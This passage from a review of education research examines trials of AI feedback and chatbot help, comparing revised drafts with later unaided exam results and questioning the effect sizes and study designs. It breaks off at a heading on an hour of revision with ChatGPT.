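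Other studies often use weak comparisons. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Generated Feedback on Math Quiz Scores* reports an experiment with 170 schoolchildren, in which pupils who scored below 80% on a quiz got feedback and then took a similar quiz. Those who got AI explanations and hints improved by 0.40 SD more than those who learned only which answers were right. The result supports giving explanations, but explanations from a teacher or textbook might have worked just as well.

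Meta-analyses differ in the same way. According to EdCentral, Cai and colleagues combined 61 studies of feedback in educational software, most of them from before ChatGPT, and found a benefit of 0.44 SD over no feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students and found an average difference of 0.25 SD between AI and human feedback. The confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the data are compatible with no difference. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated feedback on writing, found no significant effect for feedback from ChatGPT.

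Published averages may also be too high, because studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, which covered many uses besides feedback. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimated average effect to about 0.20 SD, roughly a third of the uncorrected estimate.

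Studies can differ in which standard deviation (SD) they use to calculate an effect size. In Zurich, the teacher group outscored the AI group in argumentation by 0.45 points. Dividing that by the revised essays' SD of 1.05 gives an effect of about 0.43, but Weidlich and colleagues report 0.82. In Michigan, dividing a lead of 5 percentage points by an SD of 17 gives about 0.3, but Lu and colleagues report 0.50. Both teams probably used the smaller SD that remains after adjusting for students' first drafts. This is legitimate, but it makes their effects look larger than they would with the ordinary SD of marks.

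### Learning or compliance

A better draft doesn't show whether the student learned from the comments or just complied with them, as with the history essay that rose from 62 to 70. One of the Michigan criteria required students to say that almond milk and oat milk are "substitutes in consumption", and one student had written only "substitutes". An assistant added a question to the AI's comment, asking what kind of substitutes they were. The revised essay would meet the criterion even if the student just copied the phrase from the lecture notes.

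Essays in these experiments are usually marked on the same criteria that the feedback addressed, which makes the problem worse. Weidlich and colleagues did this deliberately so that they could attribute improvements to the comments, and Lu and colleagues did much the same. This is a sensible way to measure whether students use the feedback, but it gives full credit to a student who treats the comments as a list of corrections. Students without feedback have no such list, so they may score lower on the revised draft partly because they don't know what the marker wanted.

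Improvement in a draft can also understate what a student learned. A student who understands a comment but doesn't bother to revise may still write a better essay next time, so some of the students who didn't change a single character could have learned something.

Weidlich et al. and Farrokhnia et al. measured only the revised essays, not how well students performed without help. Meyer et al. also set a second essay on a different topic, and Lu et al. gave students a quiz the day after the final drafts were due, but neither found a significant advantage for the students who had received the AI's help.

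## What can students do once the AI feedback is taken away?

In most trials, once AI feedback is taken away, students who had it do about as well as students who never did. Their advantage on the assisted work largely disappears, but there is little evidence that the feedback left them less able. The best unaided results come from a trial in which students had to judge their own drafts before seeing the AI's comments.

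### What a lost skill would look like

Suppose a year group averages 60 on an essay in September. Half the students then revise their coursework with AI feedback and average 74 on it, while the other half revise without it. In December everyone writes a new essay without AI. The students who never had AI feedback average 66, and the table gives four invented results for those who did.

| December average of students who had AI feedback | What it would mean |
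|---|---|
| 70 | They learned more than the other half |
| 66 | The feedback taught them nothing extra, but cost them nothing |
| 63 | They improved, but less than they would have without it |
| 57 | They lost skill they had in September |

In all four cases, marks fall from 74 when the AI is removed. We should expect marks to fall when help stops, so the fall doesn't show that students have lost a skill. To find out whether they have, a researcher needs a comparison group that never had the feedback, and preferably also a test from before the feedback began.

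### New tasks and missing hints

The English-essay trial by Meyer and colleagues had such a comparison group. Chen and colleagues report that students who had received AI comments on their first essay scored 0.13 SD higher on the second. If the comments had no lasting effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about a quarter of such trials. But 0.13 is not much smaller than the 0.19 SD advantage on the revised essays, so the result doesn't show that the benefit disappeared either.

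Chen and colleagues also describe a trial by Kinder and colleagues (2025) with 269 trainee teachers in Germany. The trainees read a fictitious teacher's recommendation for a pupil and wrote a paragraph agreeing or disagreeing with it. Half then received GPT-4 feedback on their paragraphs, and half received a fixed expert explanation that included the right decision. On a new case, the AI feedback group justified their decisions better, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, but their decisions were no more accurate. This is fairly encouraging, because the comparison group also received good feedback. However, the new case was the next thing the trainees wrote, so the trial tested transfer but not whether the learning lasts.

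Programming courses allow a more direct test, because an instructor can switch the comments off partway through. Zhou and colleagues did this in the trial described earlier, in which beginners got stuck less often with GPT-4's comments. In their 141-exercise course, the comments were available only during the first part of each module. Once the comments were off, almost all the benefits disappeared, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The comments apparently neither taught students how to get unstuck nor made them worse at it.

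Chen and colleagues summarise another trial, by Pankiewicz and Baker (2025), in which 248 students took programming tests two months apart. Between the tests, some students received GPT-4o feedback on compiler errors, the messages a programmer sees when code is too faulty to run. Both groups scored about the same on the final test, which they took without the feedback, but the students who had received it earlier finished in 27 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the others. They may have learned to understand the error messages, which would be a real skill that counting correct answers doesn't measure.

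An earlier experiment with hints from GPT-3.5, *Large Language Models (GPT) for automating feedback on programming assignments* (2023), had a similar result for speed, but when students moved on to harder exercises without hints, those who had been using them were significantly less likely to succeed in their first several attempts. They then seemed to recover fairly quickly. The guidance hypothesis would predict the initial drop in success, but the quick recovery suggests that these students had got out of the habit of checking their code but could still do it.

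### Peer reviews without the prompts

The best-known study of this question, *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024), looked at students who were giving feedback themselves. It was an experiment with 1,625 students in 10 courses that used RiPPLE, a platform where students write study materials and review each other's. Superficial reviews were a known problem on RiPPLE. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023) reports that under one version of the review form, over half of the students gave the material the highest rating.

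The AI in this experiment was not generative. It dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and it combined several simple checks on each review. Fixed rules looked for a suggestion, a measure of similarity in meaning gave a rough idea of whether the review was relevant, and another check compared the review with the student's earlier ones. If a review seemed too vague or too short on detail, the program prompted the student to improve it. A student who wrote "Great work, very clear" for the fifth time would presumably have got a prompt, but the program would not have written a better review for them. (RiPPLE has since added LLM comments, in several workflows that Alsaiari and colleagues compare.)

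Every student worked with the prompts for the first four weeks. Darvishi and colleagues then randomly divided the students into four groups for another four weeks. The students wrote 11,243 reviews in that second period, or about seven each.

| Support in weeks 5 to 8 | Quality of reviews |
|---|---|
| AI prompts, as before | The standard for comparison |
| Nothing | Clearly worse: shorter, less relevant and more repetitive |
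| A self-monitoring checklist | Worse than with the prompts |
| AI prompts and the checklist | Highest on average, but not significantly better than the prompts alone |

Hedrih (2024), in *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*, reports that the program also flagged more of the unassisted reviews as needing revision. Accounts of the checklist differ slightly. Darvishi and colleagues conclude that it could help fill the gap left by the AI, while Hedrih describes the reviews written with it as about as poor as those written with no support.

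Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it. Four weeks of prompts did not build a habit strong enough to match the effect of continued prompting. The students did all the writing themselves, so they can apparently come to depend on AI feedback even when it gives them no text to copy.

But the experiment can't show that students lost any skill, because it had no group that had never used the prompts. Students whose prompts were removed after four weeks may still have written better reviews than if they had never had them, though not as good as those written with the prompts still on. In the invented example, this is like knowing that students scored 74 with help and less without it, but not how the other half did.

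The measures also favoured the students who kept the prompts. The researchers judged quality partly by repetition, relevance and length, and the prompts reminded students to fix reviews that were repetitive, irrelevant or lacking in detail. The same problem arose with revised essays that were marked on the criteria the feedback had addressed.

It's also unclear whether the students without prompts couldn't write better reviews or just didn't bother. Many students find reviewing a stranger's practice material a chore, and prompts may work mainly by making a careless review more trouble to write than a decent one. If so, removing the prompts shows how much effort students make when nobody is checking, which matters to teachers but isn't a measure of skill. However, the students without prompts did not spend significantly less time on their reviews, which complicates this explanation. In *How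 Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that Darvishi and colleagues inferred a decline in students' agency from the quality of their reviews without measuring it directly.

### Judging the draft before the AI does

Ates tested feedback from an LLM much more directly. The trial involved 1,176 first-year students in biology, chemistry and physics courses at four universities. It randomly assigned 48 whole course sections to one of four kinds of feedback, so that classmates wouldn't share information across groups.

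Students wrote short scientific arguments of a few hundred words, received feedback and revised them, three times over about six weeks. They got their feedback in one of these ways:

- Peer feedback: two classmates commented on the draft, and there was no AI.
- Direct AI feedback: GPT-5 commented as soon as the student submitted the draft.
- Reflective AI feedback: the student first assessed the draft against the marking criteria, then saw GPT-5's comments.
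- Hybrid feedback: the student assessed the draft, read comments from two classmates and then from GPT-5, and wrote a memo of 100 to 150 words on which suggestions they had accepted, changed or rejected.

The AI could point out strengths, weaknesses and missing evidence, suggest what to revise and ask questions, but Ates configured it not to rewrite the student's text. The trial is therefore good evidence about feedback as distinct from rewriting. In the tenth week, about two weeks after the last round of revision, all the students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, without AI or internet-capable devices.

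The table gives averages adjusted for differences between students at the start. Markers scored each argument from 4 to 16. The last two columns use standardised scores, where zero is about average for the whole trial.

| Feedback | Gain from draft to revision (points) | New argument without AI (out of 16) | Test of science concepts | Self-regulated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 2.84 | 11.82 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
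| Direct AI | 3.41 | 11.46 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Reflective AI | 4.07 | 12.61 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Hybrid | 4.31 | 12.88 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Direct AI feedback improved drafts more than peer feedback did, with an effect size of 0.25. On the new argument, which students wrote unaided, those who had received direct AI feedback scored 0.12 SD lower than those who had received peer feedback, but this difference was not statistically significant. A teacher who looked only at the revised drafts would have chosen direct AI feedback, even though it showed no advantage on the unaided essay.

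Students who assessed their drafts first did better on both measures. On the unaided argument, the reflective group scored 0.39 SD higher than the direct AI group, and the hybrid group scored 0.48 SD higher. Both also outscored the peer feedback group, by 0.27 and 0.36 SD. The hybrid group scored a little higher than the reflective group throughout, but never significantly, which suggests that self-assessment may account for most of the benefit. On the test of science concepts, only the hybrid group did significantly better than the direct AI group.

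Self-regulated learning followed a similar pattern. Ates measured it with a questionnaire and platform records of behaviour such as returning to the criteria or spacing out revisions. The reflective and hybrid groups scored significantly higher than the direct AI group. The direct AI group had the lowest average of the four, but it was not significantly below the peer group. In interviews, students in the reflective group described the AI's comments as something to compare with their own judgement, not as an answer key.

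Ates acknowledges that the trial can't show whether self-assessment worked because students judged their own drafts before the AI did or because they did more work. The reflective and hybrid groups spent extra time evaluating arguments, and the hybrid group also had to justify its decisions in writing. A fairer comparison would give the direct AI group an equally long task, such as another practice argument.

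Students in the peer group also practised judging, by reviewing their classmates' drafts, so the direct AI group was the only one that never had to evaluate an argument before revising. It also had the lowest score on the unaided argument, which fits the idea that students need to practise judging work. However, the reflective group beat the peer group, though both practised judging. Judging one's own work may be better practice than judging a classmate's, or the AI's comments may have helped once students had something to compare them with. A group that assessed its own drafts without AI feedback would have helped to settle this, but the trial didn't include one.

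Ates also estimates that better uptake of feedback and better self-regulation together account statistically for a little under half of the reflective and hybrid groups' lead over the direct AI group on the unaided argument. This estimate deserves some scepticism because students in the reflective and hybrid groups had more ways to score on uptake. Ates measured uptake partly by whether a student's revisions matched an issue in the feedback, and in those two groups a match with the student's own self-assessment could also count.

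The disadvantage of direct AI feedback was larger for students who began with low feedback literacy. These students may find it hard to decide which comments deserve attention, so having to form their own view first could help them more. Ates ran several tests of whether the effects differed between kinds of student, and only this difference was significant. Ates also had not planned this analysis, so the result could easily be a coincidence.

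All three groups with AI feedback were trained to use generative AI before they began, while the peer group was not. The direct AI group still did no better than the peer group on the unaided argument, so training was evidently not enough by itself to give these students an advantage. But the trial didn't test the effect of training, since no group used the AI without it, and untrained students might have done worse.

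### Physics hints and the school exam

Dai and colleagues ran two five-week trials at a high school in southwest China and measured the results with the school's ordinary final exams. They report 387 students, 121 in the first trial and 266 in the second. They may have counted some students twice, because the second trial recruited from the whole year group that the first trial's students came from.

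In the first trial, students handed in the physics homework problems they had got wrong. Two days later, and again after seven days, some of them received the same problems to retry, with AI hints based on their mistakes. The hints explained the relevant principle and suggested where to start, but gave no formulas or final answers. Students who were still stuck could then look at the workbook's answers. Another group received the same problems with only the workbook answers, and a control group received nothing. The school banned smart devices in class, so the researchers delivered everything on paper.

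The abstract highlights a gain of 0.673 standard deviations (SD) for low achievers with AI hints and a loss of 0.539 SD for medium achievers without them, so the two results are not effects of the same AI. The table gives both groups' exam results relative to the control group, in SD.

| Students, by earlier exam score | Repeated problems with AI hints, then answers | Repeated problems with workbook answers only |
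|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Lowest third | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Middle third | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Top third | 0.11 | −0.04 |

Low achievers gained slightly more from the workbook answers (0.74) than from the AI hints (0.67). The first gain narrowly missed statistical significance and the second narrowly reached it, but that is no reason to credit the AI with the gain. Both groups made second and third attempts at problems they had got wrong, which seems the more likely cause. The hints look more useful for the middle third, who did significantly better with them than with the workbook answers alone. Perhaps these students could solve many of the problems with a hint, and those without hints turned to the answers too soon.

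The lowest third consisted of only 13 students with AI hints, 16 with workbook answers and 10 in the control group, so two or three unusually good or bad exams could change the result a lot. Across all 121 students, neither kind of help had a significant effect.

In Dai and colleagues' trial, top students reported less self-regulated learning afterward, by 0.48 SD among those given AI hints and 0.97 SD among those given workbook answers. The AI hints probably didn't cause the decline, because it was larger among the students who didn't have them. The researchers required students to submit their mistakes and then chose their review problems, so strong students who already had a revision plan may have stopped following it.

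The second trial let students ask for help. In one group, they could choose between hints, explanations of concepts and extra practice problems. In another, they could only identify what they found difficult, and the system chose the kind of help. Neither version affected exam scores overall. Among the top third, students who could choose scored 0.38 SD higher than the control group, but this figure is doubtful because only 48% of all students who could choose used the service. If top students used it at the same rate, the ones who did would have needed to gain about 0.8 SD from a handful of requests each.

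Students who could choose their help also reported lower autonomy, by 0.27 SD on average and 0.38 SD among low achievers. The decline was mostly on questions about planning and managing their own study. When the system chose the help, neither autonomy nor exam scores changed significantly. These results could mean that weaker students leave more of their planning to the system when they can request help, although their exam scores did not fall significantly over the five weeks.

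### Lost skill or no gain

These studies are better evidence that students gain no skill from AI feedback than that they lose skill. None of the trials with a comparison group found that AI feedback significantly lowered students' overall scores on later unaided work. The most quoted evidence for dependence comes from a study by Darvishi and colleagues, which had no group that could show a loss of skill.

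The trial by Ates comes closest to showing that AI feedback leaves students worse at unaided work, but even there the direct AI group seems to have improved. Its students averaged 10.5 out of 16 on a similar argument before the trial and 11.5 on the unaided one at the end, although the topics differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. It is more plausible that they improved less than they could have. The confidence interval for their difference from the peer group runs from about 0.3 SD worse to almost no difference, which is compatible with a small disadvantage but with hardly any benefit. They clearly gained less than the students who assessed their own drafts first.

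Students who gain nothing from AI feedback are still worse off if it replaces something that would have taught them more. A student might lose out by asking a chatbot instead of reviewing a classmate's draft or rereading their own against the marking criteria, but may lose nothing if they would otherwise have revised alone.

All of these trials were also short. Five or ten weeks may be too little time for a student to lose a skill built over years of schooling, and most students now have access to AI feedback for much longer. Longer studies seldom include a comparison group without AI. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, followed 283 Estonian undergraduates who got AI feedback on their reflective essays throughout a semester. They conclude that the feedback was fast and easy to provide at scale, but not enough on its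 own to make students reflect better. Because this study had no such group, it can't show whether the students would have reflected more without the feedback.

The clearest sign of harm so far comes from students using AI for practice rather than feedback. Dai and colleagues cite a trial with about a thousand high school students, in which those who practised with GPT Base, a standard chatbot without safeguards for learning, later did worse on tests taken without it.

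## Do students learn less when AI gives answers instead of comments?

Students can learn less when AI does their exercises for them, although students who use a chatbot for explanations sometimes learn more. Feedback comes after a student's own attempt, so these findings are not evidence about it. Answer-giving AI is still a useful comparison because it shows what can happen when students hand over a whole task. A few trials also tested chatbots that gave hints instead of answers, and hints are closer to feedback.

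### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial in which GPT Base left students worse at maths. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's maths. In each session, students worked on practice problems, then took an exam without help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

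One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and was instructed only to act as a maths tutor. A third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and drew on advice from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% compared with the textbook group, but its users scored 17% lower than that group on the exam. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as the textbook group.

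Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a crutch, and The Hechinger Report notes that students often asked it for the answer. But GPT Base also got the problems right only about half the time, and its step-by-step method was wrong in 42% of cases. Some students may therefore have failed exam questions because they had learned a wrong method, not because they had skipped the practice. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and told it to withhold them, so comparing the two chatbots can't separate these explanations. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should improve their teaching but also make students more tempted to copy their answers.

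Students with GPT Base lost about 5 percentage points on the exam, which is less than a 17% loss may sound. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the loss to 0.19 SD, and the textbook group's scores had an SD of about 28 points. A 5-point loss equal to 17% of the textbook group's average implies that the group averaged only about 31%.

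GPT Tutor's advantage disappeared once students worked alone, as in most trials of AI feedback. Hints on an unsolved problem aren't quite feedback, though, since a student can ask for one before trying to solve it.

### The same model with different instructions

*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (Li, Liu and Ye, 2026) reports a trial that came closer to isolating the effect of hints. It involved 583 students on 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. *The Answer Machine*, a review of the paper, gives the main results. Some students practised with standard ChatGPT, some with a guided version of the same model, and some with only a search engine. The only difference in the guided version was about 200 words of instructions to break problems down, supply background knowledge and never give the final answer.

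Students who used standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice than those who used a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a pencil-and-paper exam. Students who used the guided version scored 9.23 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group and 13.41 points higher than the standard ChatGPT group. Both chatbots used the same model, so better answers probably don't explain the difference.

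Students spent about a minute on each problem with standard ChatGPT and 0.49 minutes (49%) longer with the guided version. Each extra minute of practice with the guided version was associated with 4.3 more exam points, while extra time with standard ChatGPT made no clear difference. Students chose how long to practise, so some of this association may be due to keener students practising longer.

Students rated the guided version as more useful but used the standard one 12.9% more often. The guided version helped most when students already knew the course material, perhaps because beginners can't do much with a hint.

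Hints don't always have such a large advantage. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Bassner and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich, in which programming students had 90 minutes for an exercise, with either a tutor designed to guide them, unrestricted ChatGPT or no AI. Both kinds of AI raised scores on the exercise, but the three groups' gains on an unaided test of knowledge did not differ significantly.

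### Students who learned more with a chatbot

Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective college in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI, and the rest could use the web and the college library but no AI. Everyone then took a short test without help.

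Students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those with access to it got 7.2 percentage points more, a gain of 0.28 SD. A week later everyone took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without AI. The students who'd had access earlier scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the test, or 0.21 SD, and graders rated their essays 0.24 SD better. These later results narrowly miss statistical significance. If access to AI made no difference, a test gap this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

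Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain. Students who had used AI while studying were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody seems to have broken the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller gain on that test is more trustworthy in this respect.

About 70% of the students with access used AI, mostly to explain concepts. From the chat logs, the researchers judged that 61% of users had worked with the AI, 9% had made it do the work and 27% had done some of each. Graders rated the essays of students who had it do the work 1.50 standard deviations (SD) better than those of students without access. A week later, when writing alone, they scored on average 0.14 SD below the same comparison group.

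This is limited evidence of a difference between performance and learning, because the 9% of users who had AI do the work were only six or seven students, and they chose to use it that way. They might have learned little without it too. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes put that share at 32%.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke also found gains in an experiment that Contractor and Reyes summarise. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 university students studied two excerpts from a microeconomics textbook. Those who also had a GPT-4 tutor based on the text scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than those with the textbook alone. Students who got the tutor only after ten minutes of reading scored 0.13 SD higher, which was not statistically significant.

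This result is weak evidence against always having students work alone before turning to AI, an idea the trial by Ates seemed to support. But reading for ten minutes is very different from judging one's own draft, and the students who had to wait also had less time with the tutor.

### Why the trials disagree

The table shows the four trials that differ most clearly, leaving out the versions of the chatbots that withheld answers.

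| Trial | What students did while AI was available | What the comparison group had | Effect on later unaided scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Solved maths problems that counted towards grades | Textbooks and notes | −0.19 SD |
| Li, Liu and Ye | Solved analytics problems | A search engine | −4.18 points |
| Contractor and Reyes | Read about a new topic and wrote an essay | The web and a library | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD after a week |
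| Fischer, Rau and Rilke | Studied two textbook excerpts | The excerpts alone | +0.34 SD |

The comparison groups don't explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A search engine might help students more than a textbook does, and the comparison group in Berlin had only the reading. But the students without AI at Middlebury also had Google open in their browsers, and those with AI still did better. In Turkey, students with AI did worse than those with textbooks and notes.

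A better explanation is that students solving set problems could get the AI to do what they were meant to practise. In Berlin, students had texts to understand and, as far as the summary shows, no exercise to give the AI. At Middlebury, students could have had the AI write their essay, but most asked for explanations. Other trials offer some support. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who asked AI for hints did better on later unaided problems than people who asked for answers, though the participants chose what to ask for.

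Stronger evidence comes from six trials that randomly assigned people to be steered towards different ways of using the same AI. In one of them, Gallegos (2026, *Guidance Over Adoption*) tested guidance emails to econometrics students in Chile. Contractor and Reyes report that steering students towards learning instead of collecting answers raised later test scores in four of the six trials.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, though. Contractor and Reyes also summarise two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in Germany on learning to program. In one, an accidental restriction interfered with copying and pasting, and students with ChatGPT later scored 0.25 SD higher than students without it. In the other, they scored 0.42 SD higher. With 107 and 69 students, neither gain was statistically significant, and the experiments can't show which was larger. The results don't suggest that blocking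 copy and paste is enough to make a chatbot educational, and students can still read an answer and retype it.

Stakes may matter because they affect what students want from the AI. In Turkey, correct practice answers earned marks, so students had a good reason to ask the AI for them. At Middlebury, students' test answers and the quality of their essay earned them tickets in a lottery with 30 prizes of $100. They also knew from the start that they would have to show what they had learned. In the copying experiments described earlier, people who knew about a memory test could largely protect their memory while offloading. But the Turkish students had an exam in every session and still did worse. None of these trials randomly varied the stakes.

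Time limits may also make AI look better than it would at home. At Middlebury, most students used the full 35 minutes, and anyone who finished the whole session early had to wait before leaving. AI couldn't save them much time, so the students who had it spent slightly less of the session writing and slightly more reading and searching. At home, a student whose chatbot finishes the essay in two minutes can do something else. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this and say they measured how much students learn from a fixed amount of study time. But the Turkish students also had fixed sessions, so a time limit doesn't protect students who spend the session copying.

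A trial with ordinary homework found neither a gain nor a loss in learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proofs in which 75 students got AI tools earlier than 78 others. The tools gave feedback as well as other help, so the trial did not test answer-giving alone. Students with earlier access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjusting for their previous scores. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the students still waiting for access averaged 71.52, a difference that chance could easily produce.

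Contractor and Reyes combined 14 trials, excluding their own, and found that AI raised unaided scores by an average of 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is decent evidence that AI can help students learn, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI that gives answers. The average includes GPT Base, the physics hints from southwest China and teacher-guided chatbot sessions in Nigeria, so it depends heavily on which uses researchers chose to test.

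### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Most of these trials lasted between an hour and a few weeks. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. They had each student's homework scores, the time between opening and submitting assignments, and the results of monthly closed-book exams.

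Strömberg and colleagues did not have records of AI use. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked students which month they had first used generative AI, and teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. About 80% had started by then. The study treats every month after a student's first use as a month of AI use, whether or not the student used AI for homework.

To estimate the effect, the study compared the change in scores after students started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never started, a method called difference-in-differences. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the average for students not yet using AI. After about six months, users' exam scores had fallen from about 100 to about 80, while the scores of students who never used AI stayed near 100. The estimated effect is therefore (80 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −20, a loss of 20%.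 Over the same period, users' homework scores rose by 18%, and their time on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45.

The researchers infer copying from how fast students worked. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users finished assignments in under 50 minutes, which even the fastest students without AI rarely managed. These AI users got high homework scores but low exam scores. A student who had lost interest in school might also rush homework and fail exams, but wouldn't normally get excellent homework marks.

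AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent as long. Their earlier exam scores were about average, so they didn't start out stronger. This fits the Middlebury result reasonably well, because in both cases AI did no apparent harm to students who studied as long as everyone else. But nobody assigned these students to work slowly, so making faster students take longer might not raise their scores.

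Strömberg and colleagues also report that losses on entrance exams grew over about two years. Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college one. Losses could well build up slowly, because these exams cover several years of lessons, and a student who started using AI shortly before the exam would have learned most of the material without it.

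The evidence for this growth is weaker than the evidence from monthly exams. The researchers compared students who sat the entrance exams in 2025 after different lengths of AI use, rather than following the same students through a series of exams. Students who started early may have differed from those who started late. The headline losses also apply to a small group, since few students used AI before mid-2023. Across all users, the average loss on each entrance exam was about 7%.

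### Could something else explain the Chinese results?

A student who falls ill or loses interest might start using AI at the same time as their scores begin to drop. Strömberg and colleagues point out that average scores almost never fell this far among students who weren't using AI, with only five such cases. Users and non-users also had nearly identical exam scores before the users started. Losses were larger among heavier users, from 5% for students who reported up to an hour a week to 30% for those who reported five hours or more. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the losses, although students who were struggling for other reasons might also use it more.

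The size of the loss is harder to believe, because 1.4 SD of students' average monthly scores is enormous for any influence on schooling. Averaging across subjects shrinks the SD, which makes the effect look larger, but the loss in maths alone was still 0.84 SD. Strömberg and colleagues consider their results similar to the Turkish ones because their 22% loss in maths is close to the Turkish 17%, but their loss is more than four times as large when measured in standard deviations.

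The time students saved on homework was only 5 to 6% of their weekly study time. For exam scores to fall by 20%, students must have missed unusually valuable practice, copied other schoolwork too, or learned less in class as a result. Strömberg and colleagues suggest all three possibilities, but their data can't show which happened.

The results for the earliest users are especially odd. Some students said they started using generative AI in September or October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By early 2023, these students' estimated exam losses were about 25%, larger than the losses among students who started later with much better models. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county, launched only in August 2023. It's difficult to see what the earliest users could have been copying from. Some probably gave the wrong month, but if they had started later, their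 scores should have fallen later too.

The study is fairly good evidence that students who use AI heavily for homework can do better on the homework but worse on exams. Its estimate of how much worse needs to be confirmed in settings where researchers can observe how students use AI.

### Word problems and graphs

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI use in ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. They couldn't see whether students had a chatbot open, so they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. If students were using AI to get through their work, they should have sped up mainly on the word problems.

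After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems. By late 2025, the drop was 31% in high school and 27% in college courses, but only 9% in middle school. There was no clear change in grade 5, where children probably have less freedom to use chatbots. The data included 3.2 million records of students' work going back to 2015, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

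Many US colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in maths courses, and some students take it under supervision while others take it at home. Response times on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests but didn't change in supervised ones. If students had become faster at word problems, they would have been faster in supervised tests too.

The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* mentions a similar pattern in a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades. The share of top grades in courses with a lot of writing or programming rose 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of unsupervised homework.

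Faster work doesn't prove that students learned less, so Rismanchian and colleagues also examined placement tests that students retook after practising in ALEKS. On supervised retakes, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1, or four right answers for each wrong one, and cutting those odds by 25% leaves 3 to 1, or 75% right. The confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall, so the true loss could be trivial or serious. On unsupervised retakes, the odds rose by 85%.

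FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* gives a larger drop, from about 80% correct to about 60% on supervised tests. That would cut the odds of a correct answer by more than 60%, compared with the 25% that Rismanchian and colleagues estimate after allowing for trends in graph problems and differences between questions.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use easily explains why results got worse in supervised tests and better in unsupervised ones. A change in the maths curriculum, for example, should have affected both in the same direction. But the pattern could also have two separate causes. Students may be using AI to answer questions in unsupervised tests, while new students are worse at word problems for an unrelated reason, such as weaker reading. Weaker reading would affect word problems more than graphs.

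Using AI on the first test could also reduce how much students learn from later practice. ALEKS uses students' answers to identify what they still need to learn. If a student gets a chatbot to answer the word problems on that test, the program may mark them as already learned and assign less practice on them. The student could then do every exercise without AI and still do badly on word problems in the retake.

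The records of study time and the placement tests come from different groups of students, so the data can't distinguish these possibilities or show whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later struggled. McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, employs four of the paper's five authors, though it has no obvious interest in finding that students learn less on its platform. AI agents that can operate a browser may soon do the graph problems for students as well, which would make the comparison harder to repeat.

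## Do students try less hard and check themselves less?

People who have just had access to AI answers then solve fewer problems alone and may give up slightly more often. It is much less clear that AI feedback has a similar effect. The best-known evidence covers a single hour of revision, in which students with AI feedback monitored their work about as often as students without it.

Test scores may not show a loss of effort right away. A student who stops rereading drafts may still write a good exam essay this term because of habits from earlier years. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure effort and self-checking directly, with methods ranging from tracking mouse clicks to questionnaires.

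### An hour of revision with ChatGPT

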